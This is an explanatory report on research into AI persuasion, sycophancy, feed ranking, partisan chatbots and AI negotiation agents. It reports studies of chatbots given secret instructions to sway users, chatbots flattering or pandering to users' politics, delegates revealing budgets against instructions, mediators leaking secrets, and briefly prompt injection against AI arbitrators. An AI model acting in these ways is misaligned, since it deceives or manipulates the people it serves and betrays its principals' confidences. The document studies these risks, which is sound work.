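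There is little sign that people have become better at catching the mistakes that remain. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether an AI tool had extracted the right information from documents. Some were given the full text, some the relevant passage, and some an AI-written explanation. The passage led to judgements about as accurate as the full text did, and in less time. The explanation was also quick to use, but it made people less likely to notice errors. A tram chatbot would therefore do better to show residents the relevant line in the budget than to explain why its answer is correct.

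### Relying on AI for beliefs

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people relied too much on AI for single answers. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) examines belief offloading, a broader behaviour in which people use an outside resource to form, keep or revise a belief. In the paper's full definition, the person holds the belief partly because of how the AI presented it, reasons or acts on it, and still holds it later in other situations.

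A resident who accepts a chatbot's view that the tram is poor value, signs a petition and still repeats the argument a year later has offloaded a belief to the chatbot. Asking it for the date of the council meeting is only looking something up. Guingrich and colleagues worry that, because millions of people use the same few chatbots, one update to a chatbot could push many people's beliefs in the same direction.

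Their paper defines the problem but does not measure it. Other researchers' experiments cover parts of the definition. AI can clearly cause people to adopt opinions, and it can also lead them to act. In one of the 2026 experiments, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and AI increased donations by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

It is less certain how long these effects last. In the 2025 study of British adults, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. One conversation therefore seems unlikely to create many lasting beliefs about policy, although corrections of conspiracy theories have lasted for at least two months. These studies do not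 show what happens to someone who consults the same chatbot every day for years.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, hypothesises about why people might too easily accept what AI tells them. People constantly watch for reasons to doubt a speaker, such as hesitation or an obvious motive. Fluent and patient help from a person usually indicates knowledge and goodwill, because it takes effort. A language model produces the same qualities with almost no effort, so they are much weaker evidence that it is right. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because the fluency is real but is not evidence of understanding. Sycophancy may lower people's guard further. Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable than others.

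Some experiments count against parts of this hypothesis. If people lowered their guard because AI seems to have no motive, telling them that it was trying to persuade them should have weakened its effect. In *Just the Facts*, the warning made no clear difference, though the experiment could have missed a small one. Costello, Rabb and colleagues also cite research in which the AI's arguments against conspiracy theories worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert. In the experiments on planting beliefs, better-educated participants and frequent AI users were somewhat harder to persuade, the opposite of what Maynard's speculation about sophisticated users would suggest.

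However, people who trusted AI more had opinions that were easier to shift in either direction. The most cautious reading is that AI persuades mainly through the claims it makes, and that trust adds to the effect. The idea that its fluency and helpfulness switch off people's normal vigilance is still a conjecture.

### Whether arguments can still justify beliefs

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will probably become far more persuasive than humans within our lifetimes, but may not become equally truthful. If such AI is widespread and people cannot tell a good argument from a merely persuasive one, they will have weaker grounds for believing anything an argument has convinced them of.

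Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. It removes a reason for believing something without showing that the belief is false. For example, a thermometer reading of 20°C is a reason to think the room is at 20°C, until someone discovers that the needle is stuck. The room may still be at 20°C, but the reading is no longer a reason to think so.

Persuasive arguments could have the same effect. Suppose a resident thinks a claim about the tram is as likely to be true as false. If arguments for claims like this convince the resident 60% of the time when the claims are true and 30% of the time when they are false, a claim that convinces the resident is 67% likely to be true (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3)). If AI raises these figures to 95% and 90%, the resident is convinced far more often, but a claim that convinces them is only 51% likely to be true (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.9)), barely more than the 50% they started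 with.

The same paper warns that persuasive AI could encourage motivated reasoning, since anyone who wants to believe something could ask for an excellent argument for it. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna thinks some worries about persuasive AI are overblown, partly because research had found AI only about as persuasive as humans in many contexts. The 2026 comparison with debaters weakens that reassurance. But McKenna's main concern applies whether or not AI is more persuasive than humans: a few powerful actors could come to dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments people draw on when they discuss public questions.

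The philosophical argument is strongest when a person has only the feeling of being convinced to go on. A resident who opens the budget has evidence that does not depend on how well the chatbot argues. It also helps to know what instructions the chatbot follows. With the truth-only instruction, GPT-4o lowered belief in mostly false theories more than twice as much as it raised it, so the fact that it had convinced someone was again weak evidence that it was right.

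Truth may also have some natural advantages in persuasion. In the first of the experiments on planting beliefs, the case against a conspiracy theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while the case for it moved 7% that far. Misleading arguments more often produced a small shift, perhaps persuading people that the theory might be partly true.

The difference was greater in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. After hearing the case against a conspiracy, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Hearing the case for it raised supportive posts by less than 9 points with any model, which could have been chance. If people behaved the same way with real posts, false beliefs planted by AI would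 spread less readily than its corrections, though people could still vote based on beliefs they would never post.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Almost all these experiments paid people to have a conversation about a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search and other familiar features, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Two other groups used an ordinary version, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation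 about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would change the result by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation would change it by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group with the slanted chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to every version, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. It probably also mattered that the mentions were short, at about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even among people who received the arguments because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

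The hidden persuasion also had a drawback for the chatbot's operator, since people who used the slanted version rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that outside auditors can look for this kind of persuasion, because the slant has to appear in the chatbot's answers.

This is good evidence that a general-purpose chatbot cannot easily change political opinions in passing. It is not conclusive because the researchers studied only one issue, kept the persuasion restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive. Small shifts could also decide a close election. People's limited attention restricts the benefits of AI in the same way, since a chatbot that corrects conspiracy theories can help only the people who talk to it about them.

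The result is less reassuring for tools that people visit to discuss a particular issue. Someone who opens the council's tram chatbot has already chosen the subject, as participants in a laboratory experiment have. In a similar test before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that either secretly favoured social media or was balanced. The favourable chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

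Before launching such a chatbot, the council could randomly assign some residents to use it and others to read the budget, and test both groups a month later on true and false statements about the tram. If the chatbot informs people well, its users should believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, whichever side those statements favour.

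## Ranking feeds and tailoring answers to each user

The council's tram chatbot reaches only the residents who go looking for it. Many more will read about the tram in a social media feed, where an algorithm chooses which posts they see first, or in an answer from a general chatbot that has some information about their politics. Both can affect how divided a town is without making any argument of their own. A feed that puts the angriest posts at the top gives each side a bad impression of the other, and one that moves them down may improve that impression. A chatbot that tailors its answers can correct one resident's misunderstanding, but it can also give supporters only the case for the tram and opponents only the case against it.

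### Moving hostile posts up and down

Platforms mostly rank posts by the clicks, comments and viewing time they are likely to attract. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a different ranking on X without the platform's help. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and sent it to a server, which reordered the posts. A language model gave every political post one point for each of eight kinds of content it contained, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts that scored four or more counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

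In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day experiment. Their feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down some participants' feeds and added extra hostile posts to other participants' feeds. The added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's own politics. Each of the two changes had its own control group.

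| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Posts moved, per person per day | 85.4 down | 10.9 up |
| Exposure compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Change in warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| 95% interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

The researchers therefore used the same classifier's scores to move people in both directions. A platform that built such a classifier to calm its users could later use it to inflame them. Inflaming them may even be easier, since adding 11 posts a day had about as large an effect as moving 85 down the feed. The intervals are too wide for a precise comparison, though, and the added posts may have been unusually effective because they matched people's politics.

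Users would probably not have complained, because 74.2% noticed no effect on their experience of X. Piccardi and colleagues also found no significant change in reposts, likes or time spent on the site. In short surveys inside the feed, people reported feeling less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more, but these differences had gone by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted.

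### Feeds ranked for social benefit

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of Americans who used those sites on a computer. They split the 9,386 participants into a control group and five groups that each had a different ranking. One ranking moved up constructive posts, such as those showing curiosity or compassion, and another did this while also moving down insults and outrage. A third added news from credible and politically varied sources. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, and the fifth replaced them with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value.

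On average, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 points out of 100, partly because people cooled towards their own. This was one of ten main outcomes, so chance is harder to rule out despite the large sample, but the estimates for all five rankings were reductions. The ranking that added news (0.044) and the one that moved hostile posts down as well as constructive posts up (0.042) each had a statistically significant effect. Moving constructive posts up did not clearly reduce polarisation by itself.

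Despite these benefits, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts defying stereotypes. The added news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on X rose by 0.32, which weakens the claim that a platform could not afford a calmer feed. Stray and colleagues could not test the effects of changing everyone's feed, including on phones, but they expect those effects to be larger because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write differently.

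A feed can change political opinions as well as affective polarisation. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied the ranking X itself used in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no detectable effect on affective polarisation.

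Turning the algorithm off did not move opinions back, probably because it had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed. A platform would have missed the shift in opinions if it had measured only affective polarisation, or if it had tested its algorithm only by switching it off. Assessors should therefore include people who are new to a ranking algorithm, and check which accounts they follow after using it.

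### Answers that change with the user

Chatbots can infer a user's politics from very little. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries and found that the models' positions shifted when the user chose different terms, included a politically loaded premise, or stated an ideology. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers differed depending on whether typical Republican or Democratic opinions had been entered into its memory and custom instructions, even when the questions were unrelated to those opinions.

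Some tailoring is harmless. A shopkeeper and a commuter may want different parts of the tram's budget explained, but both should get the same total. *AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok sometimes went further than choosing what to explain. Language models posed as users with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with them. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, recommended different news sources to different users, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

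A chatbot can also answer some users and refuse others. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared assistants from six developers and found that Claude refused to discuss contested questions with most users but engaged more with conservatives, without adopting their views. An auditor who looked only at the answers would miss this difference. The paper also found that a system's behaviour can change between versions, so old results may not apply to the current version.

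These audits used invented users, so they show what chatbots write but not how it affects readers. Agência FAPESP, reporting on a Brazilian study of "ideological chameleons", relays advice that users who want to protect themselves should ask for a neutral analysis with arguments on both sides.

### Agreeable chatbots and extreme opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots that either validated their opinions or challenged them. Short conversations with the sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with the disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and came away from them with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy.

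People's attitudes changed mainly because of one-sided facts, but their enjoyment came from validation. A chatbot might therefore be able to stay friendly and keep its users while giving them facts from both sides.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reported a more reassuring result: an ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it was clearly sycophantic. Their 1,500 participants each made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants first stated their initial leaning, then talked to the ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none at all. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but the gap between opposing sides was still 0.22 standard deviations smaller than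 without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

The more sycophantic chatbot also narrowed the gap, but by less. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn from the facts and counterarguments that even a flattering chatbot provides, and partly discount the flattery. Consistent with this, people who rarely used AI converged less.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem. Rathje and colleagues built chatbots to be sycophantic or disagreeable, and Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models in the same experiments had no effect on political attitudes. Ordinary flattery may therefore do little to make opinions more extreme, while stronger flattery can do so on polarised subjects. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had little to do with party loyalty, so their result may not apply to issues like abortion.

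Personal disputes seem to be more vulnerable. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. After a single conversation with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it than those who talked to a non-sycophantic model. The study does not show whether people would have done better with no AI. Neighbours who each ask a chatbot about the shared garden could still arrive at the meeting more convinced that the others are at fault.

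### The commercial pressure to agree

If people prefer flattery, a chatbot trained on their ratings will tend to flatter them more, even if its developers don't intend it. A rival company whose chatbot challenges users may lose them. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users rated conversations that could lead them to false beliefs, or to actions that conflicted with their own values, higher than ordinary helpful ones.

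This pressure may have a limit. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They also sent their participants' typical opening messages to 102 other models and found that sycophancy was not increasing over time. Users may prefer a flattering chatbot to a disagreeable one but dislike an extremely flattering one, in which case companies would settle on a level in between. They may already have reached that level, where a chatbot still gives far more arguments for a user's side than against it.

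Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey of over 2,000 people in 70 countries, 77% of whom wished AI were better at providing alternative viewpoints and corrections. But people who say they want opposing views may not enjoy hearing them in a conversation. A company could test this by offering a "challenge me" setting and counting how many people leave it on after a month.

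### Rival AIs for rival camps

In a more pessimistic scenario, several AIs compete, and each political camp adopts one that shares its outlook. A more accurate system exists, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and the partisan systems become skilled at making their users distrust it. Everyone still gets good answers to questions that events will soon settle. On other questions, each system gets better at defending what its users already believe. The systems then compete for people who have not yet chosen one, since they are easier to win over, until nearly everyone has a single system they rely on and little reason to leave it.

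Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, studied how models can diverge without deliberate manipulation. In what they call the "centrifugal alignment spiral", people with different politics choose different models, each model learns from its own users' feedback, and the growing differences attract more users with the same politics to each model.

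The spiral can start only if people choose AIs partly by their politics, and there is good evidence that some do. Törnberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. In that experiment, 71% of people went back to a model they had preferred before. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed about 1.67 million requests for fact-checks on X in 2025 and found that Grok's users were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity, a rival chatbot.

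The models also have to start giving different answers. Törnberg and colleagues trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. They asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The two copies chose different answers to 40.9% of the questions in one model family, 20.6% in another and 12.1% in the third. Some of these differences were probably random, but the study can't show how many because it didn't train two copies separately on the same mix of feedback. However, in all 15 runs, the copy trained mostly on Democrats' feedback gave the more Democratic answers on average.

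This was a stress test with small open models and a far more lopsided audience than real companies may have. Companies can also prevent the divergence. In another test with an even smaller model, the copies differed on 31.9% of answers when each received partisan feedback, but on only 3.8% when each received feedback from the whole population. One company can easily do this with its own users. Rival companies with different audiences would have to share their feedback or correct for its imbalance, and neither is obviously in their interest.

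Next, users have to notice the differences and choose products based on them. Törnberg and colleagues showed in a simulation that the spiral can then sustain itself, but for real users, price, quality or an employer's choice of software may matter more than politics. Partisan products may also be worse. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots, two of them overtly political, and found that the newer ones promoted on conservative websites performed unevenly.

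Finally, people would become locked in only if they stopped believing the other side's AI. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) found little sign of this. Across two experiments, 705 Americans checked political headlines with chatbots that had a left-wing or right-wing persona and matching news sources. Correct answers raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot's politics differed from the user's. This difference weakened the effect only for true headlines that were also far from the user's views. Wrong answers changed people's trust too, so openness to the other side's AI is valuable only if that AI is accurate.

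The evidence on Grok is mixed. When people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their responses split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. Grok's fact-checks attracted a mostly Republican audience, but Grok, like Perplexity, was more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate.

### The case that chatbots pull people together

Social media lets anyone publish, while a few companies build the leading chatbots and train them on much of the same writing. The essayist Dan Williams therefore expects AI to have the opposite effect to social media, and calls language models a "technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards experts (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*).

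In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026), Burn-Murdoch found that Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. All four steered people with extreme views towards more moderate positions, closer to those of experts, even when the chatbots knew the user's politics.

These "people" were language models playing survey respondents. According to a critique in UnHerd, the analysis calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's answer, and the research cited for this weighting does not support it. Suppose two simulated residents rate the tram at 10 and 90, and the chatbot's answers to them score 30 and 80. The formula moves the residents to 14 and 88, so the gap falls from 80 to 74 even though no real person has changed their mind.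 The gap will shrink whenever the chatbot's answers are closer together than the users' opinions. The analysis is therefore useful evidence that chatbots give moderate answers, but it cannot show that those answers make people's opinions more moderate.

UnHerd also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy, which is unfair, since Burn-Murdoch says the result takes it into account. The result is still hard to reconcile with *AI Pandering*, where chatbots often moved towards the user's position. Both could be right if a chatbot concedes something to a hardliner but stays more moderate than the hardliner.

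Experiments with real people, including Conlon and Schwardmann's, give the convergence argument some support. Hewitt and colleagues also found that the six models they tested had similar effects, which does not fit the idea that AIs are polarising the public, though those models did not narrow the partisan gap.

Chatbots agree with one another less on individual facts. Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts both had checked, and on 13.6% one rated a claim true and the other rated it false. Many of these claims may have been hard to judge, since human fact-checkers agreed only 64% of the time on a smaller sample.

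### Depolarisation or sameness

Even if chatbots do bring people's opinions closer together, this may not be entirely good. Opinions can converge because people have learned the same facts and understood each other's reasons, or because everyone has taken the same view from the same source, which is homogenisation. Both can happen at once. If every chatbot gave the same wrong cost for the tram, residents might quarrel less but be worse informed.

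Convergence can also favour one side. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes an experiment with AI-written summaries in which a liberal framing made readers of every political leaning slightly more liberal, while a conservative framing had a significant effect only on conservatives. If default summaries also lean liberal, readers could converge to the left of where most of them started.

To tell learning from homogenisation, an assessor needs to measure residents' knowledge and reasons as well as their opinions. Residents could answer factual questions about the tram and write down, without AI help, the best arguments on each side. If they know more and can list more arguments than a control group, their convergence probably reflects learning. If they use the same few arguments in similar words, it looks more like homogenisation, even if those arguments are all sound.

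Opinions and feelings need separate measurements too. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) examined online discussions after the launch of ChatGPT and found that positions moved further apart while hostility declined. Measuring civility alone would have shown an improvement. The paper attributes the widening gap in positions to sycophancy, as AI-assisted comments tend to echo the posts they reply to. The study was not a randomised experiment, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

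The assessor should also compare users of different systems. In this invented example, half the town uses chatbot A and half uses chatbot B, and both halves start with the same range of opinions about the tram.

| | Mean support | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before | 50 | 20 |
| Users of chatbot A, after | 35 | 10 |
| Users of chatbot B, after | 65 | 10 |
| Everyone, after | 50 | 18 |

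Each company could truthfully report that its chatbot had halved the spread of opinion among its users. But opinions across the whole town are spread almost as widely as before, and they now fall into two camps. Researchers could test whether the chatbots caused this by randomly assigning residents to chatbot A or B. They would also need to survey people who chose their own chatbot, because random assignment removes the political sorting that fragmentation depends on.

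## Negotiating and building coalitions through AI

Residents who trust different chatbots still have to agree on things like where the tram should stop or how much rent to pay. AI can help them find people to make deals with, work out the terms and check that everyone keeps to them. These tools do harm when they fail, such as when an AI delegate bargains badly or an AI mediator leaks a secret. They can also do harm when they work well, if their users want to cooperate against everyone else.

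### Six tools for making and keeping deals

Forethought's 2026 sketches describe six coordination tools. "Fast facilitation" software would interview between 3 and 300 people separately, map where they agree and disagree, and redraft a proposal until it had broad support, much as an AI mediator drafts a group statement. In "automated negotiation", each party would tell an AI delegate what it wanted. The delegates would bargain through a neutral mediator, then return with a proposed deal and an explanation of why better terms would be hard to get. "Arbitration" would let people agree in advance that an AI will settle their disputes. The AI would gather evidence, explain its decision and perhaps release money held in escrow. Either side could pay to appeal, ultimately to a court.

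"Background networking" software would build a private profile of each user's wishes from their posts, emails and chatbot conversations, then alert them to people who seem worth meeting. The other two tools would check what organisations do. With "structured transparency", an oversight body's AI would compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and report any mismatch without releasing the records. "Confidential monitoring" would let one company prove to another that it was keeping to a deal. An AI auditor would read the company's data, answer questions both sides had agreed on, then delete the data.

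Current models can do simple versions of facilitation and networking. High-stakes negotiation needs better security than exists today, and arbitration needs neutrality that both sides can verify. People will try to cheat these systems. Evidence submitted to an AI arbitrator could contain a prompt injection, and an institution could give its overseers doctored records.

Forethought limits its support to defence-favoured versions because of other risks as well as price-fixing. A small group could use the same features to plot a coup, and people may have less reason to be trustworthy if software enforces every deal. Forethought does not claim to know which designs are safe, but it sees little potential for misuse in facilitation that everyone can inspect, and worries most about tools that keep users' dealings confidential.

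### Why a neutral mediator cannot make everyone honest

Suppose a woman would sell her bicycle for anything above £40, and a man would pay up to £60 for it. A mediator privately asks each for their limit and sets the price halfway between. If both are honest, the price is £50 and each gains £10. But if the seller claims that she needs £50, the price rises to £55 and she gains £15. The buyer has the same reason to understate what he would pay. If she reports £52 and he reports £48, the mediator sees no possible deal, and they lose a trade worth £20 to them in total.

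Rational traders would choose almost exactly those figures. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) discusses the case where every cost and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of her cost plus 25, which is 51.7 here, and the buyer offers two-thirds of his value plus 8.3, which is 48.3. They trade only if his value exceeds her cost by at least 25. They therefore miss about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable, so only about 16% of the total gains are lost. No other way of bargaining does better in this case.

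Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable under quite general conditions. A seller and a buyer bargain over a single item that they cannot divide. The buyer knows its value to them and the seller knows their cost of giving it up, but each knows only the probabilities of the other's figure. The two figures are independent, their ranges overlap, and any figure within each range is possible. Both people are neutral about risk, and their wealth does not affect how much money the item is worth to them. Under these conditions, no procedure can make honesty the best policy for each side when the other is honest, leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part, run without outside money, and still produce a trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's cost.

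A cleverer mediator cannot avoid this result, because any bargaining process, however elaborate, has an equivalent in which both sides report their true figures and the mediator carries out the strategies they would have used. Keeping the figures secret from the other side does not help either, because admitting to a cost of £40 still lowers the price the seller receives. A subsidy would work, but in the example it would have to average at least £16.67 per negotiation, which equals the average gain from perfect trading.

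Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always keeps at least half of the possible gains, whatever the probabilities of the two figures, and that no procedure can guarantee more.

An AI mediator can do more by changing the conditions of the trade. If it can check the seller's invoices, her cost is no longer private. If it keeps a record of past dealings, a reputation for honesty becomes valuable. It can also bring in more traders, since the loss shrinks towards zero in large markets. The theorem also assumes that people's wealth doesn't affect how much they would pay for the item. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that efficient trade is sometimes possible when people would pay more if they were richer.

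AI agents may not bargain as theory predicts. In simulations from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents with private information reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. But they took about three rounds of offers, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25, and lost about a third of the gains after taking delay into account. In another simulation, from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a mediator came close to the best possible result when it had full information about what both sides wanted. When it had little or only rough information, the agents did better by negotiating directly. People who don't trust a mediator enough to tell it what they want may therefore do better without one.

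Negotiators may also risk less by being honest once they have agreed on a price. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 Americans negotiate the sale of a web domain in pairs. In one condition, GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted it. By then a buyer can safely admit to needing the domain quickly, because the seller can no longer use that information to raise the price. Both sides accepted the new deal in 65 of 75 pairs. The price hardly ever changed, but the proposals added terms such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer.

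Participants who were offered a revised deal rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group. Some of that difference may come from the attention they received in an interview, which the control group did not have. The researchers also did not measure what the extra terms were worth. The method could not have saved the bicycle sale, because it starts only after the two sides have agreed on something.

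### Delegates that let their users down

If bargaining skill depends on the model, people with a cheap AI agent may lose money to people with a better one. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated sales of cars, electronics and homes between AI agents. Compared with a sale between two strong agents, a weak seller facing a strong buyer earned 9.5% less on average, and a weak buyer facing a strong seller paid about 2% more. Many buyer agents revealed their budget despite being told not to, and some then paid more than the list price. The models tested are now old, but the gap between weak and strong agents has not disappeared.

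Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models in trades of real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded for them without consulting them again. In two of the four versions of the market, which ran at the same time, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12.

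The employees did not notice the disadvantage of having the weaker model. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred Haiku's set of deals. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices, so tougher instructions probably cannot make up for a weak model. The employees exchanged goods only from a market in which everyone had Opus, so the losses from having Haiku were hypothetical. The employees were also volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues.

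A strong AI delegate can sometimes benefit the people it bargains with. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, February 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a trade could help both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move itself. Players could decline the AI's help on any turn.

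Groups with the delegate achieved about 62% of the maximum possible gain, compared with 54% for people without AI in an earlier study. The adviser and the coach made little difference. In the delegate games, even people who never used the AI to make an offer seemed to do better than people without AI, because other players' delegates offered them larger trades that suited both sides. Neither improvement was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 19% of participants said they would choose the delegate next time, while 44% said they would choose the adviser.

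All the players had the same AI, so the experiment does not show what happens when one side's delegate is stronger. The kind of deal probably matters too, because chip trades can make both players richer, whereas every extra dollar a seller gets for a used bicycle comes from the buyer. Anyone choosing a delegate should therefore check how it performs in both kinds of bargaining, against weaker and stronger opponents.

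A delegate can also misrepresent its user when there is no opponent. On *Habermolt*, a public platform described in a May 2026 paper, each user's agent interviews them and stores what it learns. The agent can then join debates while the user is away, writing an opinion, ranking possible group statements and sometimes proposing one. By the time of the paper, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates.

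Opinions that agents wrote without an interview on the topic were more alike than those written after one, with an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649 (identical texts score 1). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. The agents may have filled gaps in what they knew about their users with the language model's usual answer, which would create a false consensus. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews.

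Users of the platform could correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote or may never have checked it. An operator could find out by asking a random sample of users for their own answers before showing them what their agents had written.

Flattery could do just as much harm. A tenant who wants £200 off the rent may enjoy hearing that this is perfectly reasonable, then turn down a £100 cut that was the best available. These experiments did not measure flattery by delegates, but the comparison of AI and human mediators suggested that an agreeable AI can leave negotiators more entrenched. A simple check is to have the delegate predict which offers the other side will accept. If it is flattering its user, its predictions will usually be too optimistic.

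### Mediators that leak or steer

An AI mediator that is given both sides' secrets can reveal them through the deals it proposes. If the bicycle's buyer tells it he would pay £60 and it then proposes £58, the seller can guess that the buyer could pay more. An auditor can look for leaks by changing only one side's secret and comparing what the other side sees. Some difference is unavoidable, because a mediator has to use the secrets to find good deals.

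The mediator's owner may also gain from steering the outcome. Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed a broker who maximises its own profit. In their example, where the buyer's value and the seller's cost each range from 0 to 100, the broker would allow a trade only if the value exceeded the cost by at least 50, which would block three-quarters of the worthwhile deals. Rerunning the negotiation with the two parties' names swapped would reveal favouritism towards one of them, but not a broker that overcharges both, so an auditor would also have to count the worthwhile deals that didn't happen.

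### When cooperation is the harm

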